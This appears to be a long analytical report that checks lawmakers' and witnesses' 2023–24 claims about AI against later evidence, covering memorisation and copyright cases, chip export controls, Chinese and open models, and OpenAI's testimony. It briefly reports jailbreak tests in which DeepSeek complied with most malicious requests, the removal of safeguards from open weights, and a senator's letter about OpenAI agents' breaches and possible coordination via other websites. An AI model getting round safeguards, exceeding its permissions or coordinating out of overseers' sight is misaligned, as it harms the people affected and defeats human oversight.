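The researchers counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least one in 1,000. To check that such probabilities could not arise by chance, they tested the models on a novel published after their training. Apart from the novel's copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage reached a probability of one in a quadrillion.

Most of the models had memorised little of most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely, and the researchers got a near-perfect copy of the Harry Potter book by supplying its first few words. It had memorised less than 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers suing Meta. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that some commercial chatbots also reproduced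 long stretches of books, though most attempts recovered a tenth of a book or less.

Brooks was right that a model cannot hold everything in its training data. Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, and Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens, or some 60,000 gigabytes of text. Even with excellent compression, only a few per cent would fit. But he was wrong to leave out the exceptions, which already existed when he spoke. About a quarter of the Harry Potter novel consisted of passages that the largest version of the first Llama, which Meta had released seven months earlier, would reproduce at least once in 100 tries.

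Some recent measurements have overstated memorisation. One 2026 paper reported that certain models could reproduce 85 to 90 per cent of a book. Cooper (2026) found in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the paper had counted matches of only five words, when researchers normally require about 37. The paper's prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, from which a model could have rebuilt short phrases. Cooper, who led the study of 200 books and has no obvious reason to play memorisation down, wrote the criticism because people planning lawsuits wanted to cite the result.

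Such findings matter in court because copyright law deals with particular works. Low average memorisation doesn't help a developer whose model contains one plaintiff's entire book. But the variation between books makes it harder for authors to sue as a group, since their claims may have little in common.

### Fair use in American courts

American judges weigh four factors when deciding whether copying is fair use: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. A purpose that differs from the original's, which lawyers call transformative, helps the case of the person who copied.

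Brooks made his fair-use argument to senators in July 2023. On the same panel, the Emory law professor Matthew Sag said that training was usually fair use, as long as the model did not reproduce the originals. Another panellist, the artist Karla Ortiz, was suing Stability AI at the time. In January 2024 Roger Lynch, the head of Condé Nast, told the Judiciary subcommittee that AI companies had built their tools with "stolen goods", and asked Congress to clarify that such training was not fair use. Coffey, representing news publishers, and LeGeyt, representing broadcasters, also opposed unlicensed use. The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis disagreed, warning that reporters rely on fair use too.

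In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether training LLMs on books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer. But according to Contreras (2026), a law professor at Utah, Chhabria's view was that such training is usually not fair use and that the authors lost because their lawyers argued poorly.

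The judges disagreed about market dilution, the idea that a model harms authors by flooding the market with new books that compete with theirs but don't copy them. Chhabria thought this could defeat fair use if authors proved it. Alsup compared the argument to complaining that schools teach children to write. If dilution counts, a developer can lose even when its model never repeats a sentence, so memorisation would matter much less.

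Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. AP (2026) reported that the deal covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and that authors or publishers had claimed 91 per cent of them. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 a book for wilful infringement, so a jury could in theory have awarded $72 billion. The settlement partly supports Lynch's phrase as a description of how one company got its books. It is not evidence against training on books that a company has bought, which Alsup allowed.

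The only appeals court to rule so far decided against ROSS Intelligence, an AI company that did not make a generative model. ROSS had used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train a rival search tool. In September 2026, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that this was not fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the summaries for much the same purpose. The court said that "ease is not a justification for copying", and *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that ROSS could have written its training questions from ten million free court opinions.

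The two sides disagree about the ruling. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders. Authors Alliance, which favours broad fair use, says in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges were wrong to protect the summaries at all, since there are few ways to state a point of law briefly. ROSS's tool generated no text and replaced one specific product, so the decision is weak evidence of how a court would treat ChatGPT.

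A better test is under way in New York, where news publishers accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of infringing 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The judge has not yet decided whether training was fair use. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the federal government supports the companies' fair use defense. By the end of August 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) listed 139 American cases, including Ortiz's. Rulings on training itself have favored Brooks and Sag somewhat more than Lynch, but both sides' claims remain open because no appeals court has settled the matter for generative AI.

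### Britain and the European Union

British law has no general fair-use doctrine. It permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, only for non-commercial research. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the model itself was not an infringing copy, because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark point about images that carried its watermark, and later got permission to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy.

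A week after the London ruling, a Munich court reached the opposite conclusion about OpenAI's language models. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that simple prompts made the models reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The court held that both the lyrics stored in the model and those in its answers were infringing copies. OpenAI appealed. The evidence in the two cases differed, because the lyrics had survived in the model in recognisable form and Getty's images had not. Brooks would therefore have been right about the model in the London case but not about OpenAI's.

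EU law allows commercial text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, so its effect depends largely on how owners opt out. Brooks told the Lords that Stability AI had received about 165 million opt-out requests for images and would honour them in later training. Without the company's full training data, outsiders cannot confirm that it has honoured them. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court applied the mining exceptions to LAION, the nonprofit whose image collection Stability AI had used, and rejected a photographer's claim.

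The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on generative AI. Its first case comes from Like Company, a Hungarian publisher that accuses Google of using its articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. In November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the court not to answer the training questions, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He analysed those questions anyway and concluded that training copies works, but that the EU's text and data mining exception neither conflicts with their normal sale nor unreasonably harms their owners.

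The Advocate General was less favourable to Google on answers that use live web content. A chatbot that retrieves a news article from the web and reuses it in a reply may infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The court often follows such advice but does not have to. If it follows this opinion, European publishers could have a stronger claim over chatbots' use of current news than over the training of models on old articles.

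Neil Lawrence told the Lords that copyright law lets anyone read a work but not copy it, and that LLMs had left this distinction "in tatters". So far the courts have not needed to abandon the distinction. They mostly accept that training involves copying, and argue over whether an exception permits it.

### Training without copyrighted work

OpenAI told the House of Lords that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it's 'impossible' to create ChatGPT without copyrighted content*, its reason was that copyright covers almost every kind of human expression, including blog posts, forum posts and scraps of code. OpenAI added that training a model only on century-old books and drawings might be an interesting experiment.

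In 2025 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, called the Common Pile, and trained two models on it. The models performed about as well as the smallest versions of Meta's first two Llama generations, which had used ordinary web text. This was better than many people expected, but those Llama models were already far behind GPT-4 when OpenAI wrote to the Lords, and no leading developer has matched the best models with such data. Openly licensed text is also usually still under copyright, because its authors permit reuse without giving up ownership.

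OpenAI's claim therefore held up, partly because copyrighted material includes material that a company has paid for. The claim does not establish whether developers could have asked permission, which is what the dispute is about. Adobe offers some evidence that they could, at least for images. Its general counsel, Dana Rao, testified on the same Senate panel as Brooks and Ortiz. Adobe had trained its Firefly generator mainly on its own licensed picture library and public-domain work. Bloomberg later reported that about 5 per cent of Firefly's training images had come from AI generators, including a rival's, so its training data was less purely licensed than Adobe's advertising suggested.

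Licensing has grown quickly. OpenAI signed agreements with the Associated Press and Axel Springer in 2023, and with the *Financial Times*, News Corp and Lynch's company, Condé Nast, in 2024. Lynch had told senators that if Congress ruled out fair use, the free market would take care of the rest. Congress did nothing, and publishers signed deals anyway, though possibly for less money. The Copyright Alliance (2026) told the New York court that strong licensing markets for AI training exist, and lost licence fees can count as market harm. The Alliance is an interested party, and deals with a few hundred large owners do not show that a developer could license most of the web, because millions of people who write forum posts and blogs have no agent to negotiate with.

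### Journalists and artists

Coffey worried that a chatbot's answer could replace the article it was based on. The evidence on traffic mostly supports her. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15 per cent when it did not. The gap may partly reflect the kinds of question that produce summaries. In January 2026 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism published figures from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that Google search had sent a third fewer readers to more than 2,500 news sites than a year earlier. Google disputes that its summaries have cut traffic overall, and nobody has measured how much of the fall comes from AI, so her claim held up in part.

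Publishers' revenue results are more mixed. *The New York Times*, which depends mainly on subscriptions, increased its revenue in both 2024 and 2025. *Business Insider*, which relied more on search, cut about a fifth of its staff in May 2025. Licences replace only a little of what publishers might lose. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was worth more than $250 million over five years. That is well under 1 per cent of News Corp's revenue, which is about $8.5 billion a year.

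Lynch predicted that many media companies would go out of business before a case reached the Supreme Court. The litigation is still under way, so his prediction can't be judged yet. More than two American newspapers are closing each week, according to Northwestern University's Medill school, but they were closing about as fast in 2023, before AI summaries were common. To prove him right, closures would have to rise clearly above the 2023 rate, especially among publishers that depend on search.

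Data on freelance work give some support to Ortiz's claim about competition. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied a large online marketplace and found that postings for image-making jobs fell by 17 per cent, relative to jobs less exposed to AI, after image generators appeared. The study covers only freelance work on one platform, and many artists are salaried or sell finished pieces, so it does not show how the profession as a whole has fared.

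### Voice and likeness

Copyright protects a recording of a song but not the sound of the singer's voice, so a convincing clone may not infringe it. At the April 2024 hearing on the NO FAKES Act, the singer FKA twigs, Warner Music and the actors' union all asked for a federal right over digital replicas. Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association wanted narrow wording that would leave room for films and satire about real people. The requests for a federal right rested on the claim that existing law left gaps, which has held up. The US Copyright Office reached the same conclusion in July 2024. A year later, a federal judge in New York dismissed most of two voice actors' federal claims against the voice-cloning company Lovo but let the actors continue under New York law.

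Members of Congress reintroduced the bill in April 2025, but it has not become law. Performers' legal protection still depends on the state they live in. Tennessee, home of much of the country music industry, extended its protection to cloned voices in 2024.

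## Claims about China, chips and open models

Members of Congress who hesitated to regulate AI often said that new rules might let China overtake the United States. Witnesses disagreed about how large the American lead was, whether export controls on chips would protect it, and whether companies should release powerful models for anyone to download. All these views were tested when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of two strong models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

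| Witness | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dewey Murdick, June 2023 | China is "never far ahead and never far behind" | Borne out |
| Murdick, June 2023 | Deploying LLMs is not a priority for China's leaders | Borne out for mid-2023, but soon out of date |
| Alexandr Wang, July 2023 | China spends three times as much on AI as the United States | Still open |
| William Dally, September 2023 | Nobody controls a "chokepoint" in AI development | Partly borne out |
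| Dally, September 2023 | Buyers who cannot get American chips will get others | Partly borne out |
| Dally, September 2023 | Leadership in AI chips will then move abroad | Still open |
| Clement Delangue, June 2023 | Restricting open science slows the United States more than China | Still open |
| Ben Brooks and Moez Draief, autumn 2023 | Open models increase competition | Borne out |
| Lords committee, February 2024 | Open models will spread but not outclass the best closed ones | Borne out |

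### The size of the American lead

At a House Science Committee hearing in June 2023, chairman Frank Lucas cited a Stanford study in which nine of the ten universities publishing the most AI papers were Chinese. Murdick, who ran the think tank CSET, answered that papers are easy to count and that China had more than four times as many people as the United States. He compared the rivalry to a long wrestling match between equals and said the United States should not panic whenever China gained an advantage. He also said that fear of China should not stop Congress from overseeing AI companies.

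Later measurements support him. In January 2026 Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, reported that every leading model since 2023 had been American. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Eric Schmidt, who had testified to the House Oversight Committee in 2023, told CNBC in May 2024 that the United States was two or three years ahead, an estimate that was too high even then. In December he told ABC that China had caught up remarkably in six months.

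Stanford University's AI Index uses a public leaderboard, on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, and was 2.7 per cent in March 2026. Such small differences can make the lead look trivial, because voters often cannot tell two good answers apart. A delay of a few months matters more when AI is improving quickly. If the seven-month lag applied to METR's time horizons, which now double about every 3.6 months, the American models would handle tasks about four times as long:

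2<sup>7/3.6</sup> ≈ 3.8

Murdick was less accurate about what China's leaders wanted. He thought they were holding back LLMs because a chatbot might mention the Tiananmen Square massacre or compare the president to Winnie the Pooh. Draft rules from April 2023 did make companies responsible for the accuracy of everything their models wrote, but the government softened the rules that summer. In August 2025 it set a target of putting AI into more than 70 per cent of key sectors by 2027. Censors still control what China's public chatbots say, but Chinese companies have built good ones anyway.

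### Spending, safety and talent

Wang, whose company Scale AI was a Pentagon contractor, wanted the Pentagon to spend more on AI. Defense One (2023) reported his claim that the Chinese military put 1 to 2 per cent of its budget into AI, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 per cent for the Pentagon. The American figure was about right, since the Pentagon had asked for $1.8 billion for AI in a budget of $842 billion. The Chinese figure is plausible, since CSET estimated from procurement records in 2021 that the Chinese military spent between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion a year on AI, or roughly 1 to 1.5 per cent of its official budget.

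According to TIME, Wang also said that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. He may have been converting his percentages into dollars. With the middle of each range and China's official 2023 defence budget of about $225 billion, the calculation is:

1.5% of $225 billion ≈ $3.4 billion

0.15% of $842 billion ≈ $1.3 billion

That is a ratio of nearly three, but CSET's estimate implies that the two militaries spent similar amounts. If Wang meant all spending, he was wrong, because private investors put about $67 billion into American AI companies in 2023 and about $8 billion into Chinese ones. Total spending by the Chinese government is harder to establish because China does not publish a figure, as Allen (2023) noted in *Written Testimony* to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created.

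Wang thought the Pentagon's data could give it an "insurmountable advantage" if it collected the data in one place. Defense Daily quotes him as saying that the department produced 22 terabytes a day, far more than the Chinese military, and wasted most of it. Much military data comes from sensors and equipment logs, so its volume is a poor measure of how useful it would be for training.

Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, told the House Science Committee that safety could set American AI apart, as it had once done for American aircraft and medicines. Rumman Chowdhury agreed that trustworthiness was the real competitive advantage. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models against American ones. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly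 malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI's job includes promoting American AI, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason. Many customers have so far chosen DeepSeek anyway, and by the time of the tests downloads of its models had risen almost tenfold since January. Matheny's analogy may still hold for hospitals and banks, which face stricter rules than a software start-up.

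Matheny also warned that a major accident could end the American lead, as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. The Hugging Face break-in was serious enough to test this warning, and American companies still have the strongest models.

Murdick put more weight on people, calling the United States' ability to attract foreign talent one of its greatest strengths. That is still true, but China now depends less on people who trained abroad. In 2025, researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution looked up about 200 contributors to DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.

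### Dally's case against controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Eleven months later, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, told senators why such controls might backfire. Dally (2023) wrote in *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA* that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because researchers publish their algorithms and anyone can send software across the world. He added that no nation or company controlled a "chokepoint".

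Dally gave his full reasoning near the end of the hearing, after Senator Blumenthal compared AI chips to nuclear technology. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-154* records him saying that customers who could not buy chips from Nvidia "will get them somewhere else". He explained that chips are useful largely because of the software written for them, and that millions of developers used CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. If they had to move to another country's chips, he said, they would write their software for those instead, and that country would take the lead.

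This was a serious argument from someone with a direct interest, since Nvidia then earned a fifth or more of its data-centre revenue from China. As a precedent, Murdick had told the House that strict export rules on American satellite parts had prompted Europe and Japan to develop satellites without them, and that American companies had lost market share. He concluded that controls would work only if allies joined in.

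Brad Smith of Microsoft testified alongside Dally and disagreed with him. Smith said a company or a country should have principles about how others use its technology, and called abuse of people's rights "the best reason in the world to lose some business". He proposed a single system of controls covering chips, cloud services and models. Allen, who worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, had already told the commission that controls were "a tool to influence the trajectory of China's AI sector".

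Dally's claim about chokepoints was weakest on manufacturing. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. TSMC of Taiwan makes Nvidia's best chips. When Senator Hawley asked in writing what an invasion of Taiwan would do to Nvidia, Dally (2023) replied in *Questions for the Record* that the company would need new sources for "a wide range of components and services". Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that had not yet made working chips.

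### What the controls did

DeepSeek seemed at first to prove Dally right. It said that the final training run for V3 had used 2,048 Nvidia chips for a total of 2.788 million hours, and it assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

DeepSeek's reported cost for V3's final training run was about a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for the chips and electricity used in GPT-4's final run more than two years earlier. DeepSeek's figure leaves out salaries, experiments and the cost of buying the chips. Its later model R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then.

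But DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, not chips from "somewhere else". Nvidia designed the H800 for Chinese customers, slowing the connections between chips to comply with the 2022 rules, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote special code to work around the slow connections. The US government banned the H800 in October 2023, and that December the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, criticised Nvidia for designing chips for the Chinese market, according to The Decoder. V3 is therefore good evidence that a loosely drawn rule failed, but only weak evidence about whether a strict one would work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

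Some chips entered China illegally. The Office of Sen. John Kennedy (2024) asked Raimondo to deal with an underground chip market that reporters had uncovered. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that supports export controls, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a best guess of 140,000.

American policy then changed direction several times, which makes its effect hard to measure. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule much like Smith's proposal, covering chips, data centres and the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempting open ones. Microsoft objected that it treated friendly countries too harshly, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May. The Trump administration also stopped sales to China of the H20, Nvidia's replacement for the H800, in April 2025, then allowed them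 again that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25 per cent share, and the Commerce Department rewrote its rules to match in January 2026.

In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Chinese buyers were turning to domestic suppliers, chiefly Huawei, as Dally had predicted. But Beijing had been trying to replace foreign chips since well before 2022, so the controls probably sped up a change already under way.

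China's domestic chips did not fully replace Nvidia's. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. The *Financial Times* reported in August that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, failed, and returned to Nvidia's. But in January 2026 Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, announced an image generator trained entirely on Huawei hardware. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15 per cent. Its data covered only a minority of the world's clusters, and Chinese companies have reason to hide theirs.

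The controls therefore appear to have limited how much compute Chinese developers had, without preventing them from building models a few months behind the best. Dally's fear that leadership in chips would move abroad has not come true so far. Nvidia's yearly revenue grew from $61 billion in the year to January 2024 to $216 billion two years later, and little of that growth came from China. But the shift he described could take a decade, since it depends on programmers abandoning CUDA. Supporters of the controls still consider them essential, as Feith (2026) argued this June in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*.

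Dally's smaller claim, that the weights of even very large models would fit on a large USB drive, held up. R1's weights take up about 700 gigabytes, so they fit on a one-terabyte drive.

### Open and closed models

The claim that openness makes AI safer came mostly from people whose organisations depend on openness. Delangue runs Hugging Face, and Irene Solaiman was its head of policy. Moez Draief ran Mozilla.ai, an offshoot of the group behind the Firefox browser, and Brooks worked for Stability AI. Shahin Farshchi, who testified alongside Delangue in Washington, was a partner at Lux Capital, which had led Hugging Face's latest funding round. Google and Microsoft sold access to closed models. Solaiman admitted that regulators should always be somewhat sceptical of industry witnesses.

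Draief told the Lords that much of the internet already ran on open software, such as the Linux operating system. He said that more people could examine open AI models, test them in different settings and fix the problems, while relying on "a few engineers in a certain part of the world" would leave flaws undiscovered. Two other witnesses at the same session doubted that this was enough, according to the transcript from UK Parliament. Adriano Koshiyama, whose company Holistic AI audits AI systems, said that academics had documented racial and gender bias in open facial recognition software for years, yet nobody had fixed the bias and people were still using the software. He said that a company selling a closed system could at least pay for independent tests and accept liability. John McDermid, a safety engineer at York, said that he would learn nothing from looking at two billion numbers,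 and that he wanted to know what data the developers had used and whether it suited the job.

DeepSeek's releases gave both sides evidence. CAISI could run the models on its own computers and publish their faults. Within a month of R1's release, the American company Perplexity had published a version retrained to answer questions that the Chinese government censors, which is the kind of repair Draief had in mind. But nobody can recall the original model, and people can use the same methods to remove safeguards. DeepSeek also kept its training data private, so McDermid would have learned little of what he wanted to know. Solaiman had pointed out that openness does not guarantee access, because many researchers cannot afford the computers to run a large model. Few university departments could run the full version of R1 without renting equipment.

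Google and Microsoft told the Lords in writing that they generally supported open technology, but that powerful open LLMs needed more guardrails because they posed serious security risks. Matheny wanted developers to test whether the largest models could help with weapons before releasing the weights. Viscount Camrose, the British AI minister, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that if open models could stay as they were, "we would be very much in favour of it", but he was worried about the next generation. Open models have since become far more capable than those he was willing to accept. No one has publicly documented a catastrophe involving them, though hackers and fraudsters do use them.

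The competition argument for open models has held up better than either side's argument about safety. Brooks told the committee that weak competition policy had left the world with "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". Draief feared that companies that had published their work were becoming more closed. After R1, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and in August 2025 the company released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Customers can now use free models for many jobs that would otherwise have required a paid, closed service. In late 2024, Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, was still urging the government not to limit open development (Computer Weekly, *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*).

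Delangue told the House that keeping AI research secret slowed the United States more than China. This claim has never been properly tested, because Washington did not restrict open models. In 2024, a Commerce Department agency studied whether to restrict them and recommended monitoring them instead. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan encouraged them.

### The Lords committee's forecast

The committee expected open models to become more numerous and sophisticated because they were getting easier and cheaper to develop and customise. It thought they were unlikely to beat the best closed models on a broad set of benchmarks within three years, but would attract customers who did not need the very best. Its sources included evidence from Stability AI and the Royal Academy of Engineering, and a thread on the question-and-answer website Stack Exchange.

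Many people predicted the opposite at the time. In June 2023 Chowdhury had told the House that, according to a leaked Google memo, the company had "no moat", meaning no lasting protection from open competitors. The number of new models also supported this forecast. Delangue said Hugging Face users had uploaded 5,000 in the previous week.

The committee's three-year forecast runs until February 2027 and will almost certainly prove correct. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, all closed, and the best open models are some months behind. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in late 2025, a smaller gap than the committee's wording suggested. The gap was particularly small in January 2025, when R1 came out six weeks after the full version of o1.

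The prediction about customers was also accurate. On 20 November 2026, two Republican House committee chairs published a report about American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well.

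The chairs call the trend a security risk, warn that removing the models later would take years, and want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A model a company runs on its own servers need not send data to China, so the main danger is what the model produces. There is some evidence of this danger. The security company CrowdStrike found in November 2025 that R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write insecure code when a request mentioned a subject the Chinese government considers sensitive. CrowdStrike could not say whether this was intentional.

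### Who expected the best open models to be Chinese

None of these witnesses predicted it in the hearings. In June 2023, openly released AI looked like an American strength. Farshchi said that MosaicML, another of his firm's investments, had built the most downloaded LLM in history, and Delangue listed open tools invented in the United States. Lucas worried about China's research papers and state subsidies, and Wang worried about its army. The Lords committee wrote that American companies led the field, "though that may not hold true forever", but did not say who might overtake them.

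Dally came closest to predicting DeepSeek's success abroad. He told the senators that other nations would build AI systems with or without American parts and sell them worldwide. He also said that if regulation stopped people from creating models in the United States, "they'll create them somewhere else". But he expected American rules to cause this, and the United States had no rule that stopped a company from releasing its weights.

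Commercial decisions were a more important cause. Meta's Llama models were the leading open models in 2023 and most of 2024, but Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025. A year later Meta, where Wang now ran AI development, released its next main model without the weights. Chinese companies had good reason to release theirs, since few foreign customers knew or trusted them and free downloads could easily win users. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up about 17 per cent of the platform's downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American models.

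In early December 2024, more than three weeks before DeepSeek released V3, Delangue predicted online, though not to Congress, that China would start to lead the AI race in 2025 because it was leading in open models. He was right about open models but wrong about the race as a whole. The House chairs now recommend that the United States build strong open models of its own, which is close to what he asked the House Science Committee to encourage in 2023.

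## What companies said about themselves and the rules they asked for

At the end of the 16 May 2023 hearing, Senator Blumenthal said he sensed a "genuine and authentic" willingness to help in the industry. In a September 2026 letter to OpenAI about breaches by its agents, Blumenthal (2026) asked why the company had not disclosed that the agents might have used other websites to coordinate, and whether it had rejected any advice from its own safety committee.

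In 2023 legislators mostly had to trust companies' descriptions of themselves. Since then former staff have testified, reporters have obtained internal documents, and a lawsuit has put OpenAI's leaders under oath.

| Speaker | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | "I have no equity in OpenAI" | Partly borne out |
| Altman, May 2023 | OpenAI is not training GPT-5 | Borne out |
| Altman, May 2023 | OpenAI has no plans to train it in the next six months | Still open |
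| Altman, May 2023 | OpenAI tests every new system extensively before release, with outside review | Partly borne out |
| Altman, May 2023 | OpenAI has strict internal security controls | Still open |
| Montgomery, May 2023 | IBM has a lead ethics official and an ethics board | Borne out |
| Zuckerberg, September 2023 | Meta had testers look for faults in Llama 2 before release | Borne out |
| Saunders, September 2024 | Hundreds of engineers could have stolen OpenAI's best models | Still open |
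| Saunders, September 2024 | OpenAI's long-term safety team collapsed after struggling for resources | Borne out |

### Altman's equity

When Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money, Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." He said he did the job because he loved it. His remark about pay was close to the truth, since OpenAI's tax filing for 2023 put his compensation at about $76,000.

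Altman owned no OpenAI shares directly. But he had run Y Combinator, a start-up investor that held a stake in OpenAI, and he still had money in one of its funds. Gary Marcus, who had sat beside him at the hearing, pointed this out in *The Guardian* in August 2024. That December, Altman told the journalist Bari Weiss that he had a very small stake in OpenAI through an old Y Combinator fund, and had previously held some through a fund run by the venture capital firm Sequoia.

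Altman confirmed his Y Combinator interest under oath in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Musk had accused OpenAI's founders of enriching themselves by abandoning its charitable purpose. His lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged Altman over his answer to the Senate. Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and said he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and stepped aside from transactions where appropriate (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled the Senate.

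Altman's answer was true of direct ownership but left out an indirect interest that was apparently small, so it is partly borne out. His investments in companies that had dealt with OpenAI matter more. A filing in the Musk case showed that he held more than $2 billion in them at the end of 2025. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) lists $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences.

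In his written statement, Altman (2023), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman praised several customers' use of OpenAI's tools. They included Stripe, in which he had invested more than a decade earlier, and two companies backed by the OpenAI Startup Fund, which he legally owned at the time: the legal software company Harvey and the language app Speak. The footnotes cite the fund's announcement of those two investments, but the statement doesn't mention his stake in Stripe or his ownership of the fund. No Senate rule obliged him to list such interests, and the examples may have been good ones. Still, a senator who heard him say he had "no equity" could reasonably have concluded that he had nothing to gain.

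Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, said he had not told the board that he owned the fund (Fortune, 2024). His ownership is not in dispute, but OpenAI described it as a temporary arrangement from which he made no money. He gave up control in spring 2024. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after Altman's return, testified in 2026 that Altman had been "forthright" about his ties to other companies, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*.

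In May 2026 James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), asked OpenAI for its conflict-of-interest policies and every document about the audit committee that reviews directors' interests. He cited press reports that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest $500 million in Helion, at a price that would have increased Helion's value more than sixfold.

### GPT-5

Senator Hawley asked whether companies should pause development for six months, as an open letter had proposed. Altman answered, "We are not currently training what will be GPT-5," and added, "We don't have plans to do it in the next six months." Hendrix's transcript runs this answer into Hawley's question, so a reader could mistake it for the senator's words.

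No public evidence contradicts the claim that training had not begun by 16 May 2023. The evidence is mixed on the other claim, about OpenAI's plans up to 16 November. On 13 November, the *Financial Times* published an interview in which Altman said OpenAI was working on GPT-5. Work on a model can mean collecting data and designing it, so this is compatible with what he told Hawley. OpenAI's announcement in May 2024 that it had "recently begun" training its next frontier model is also compatible with his testimony.

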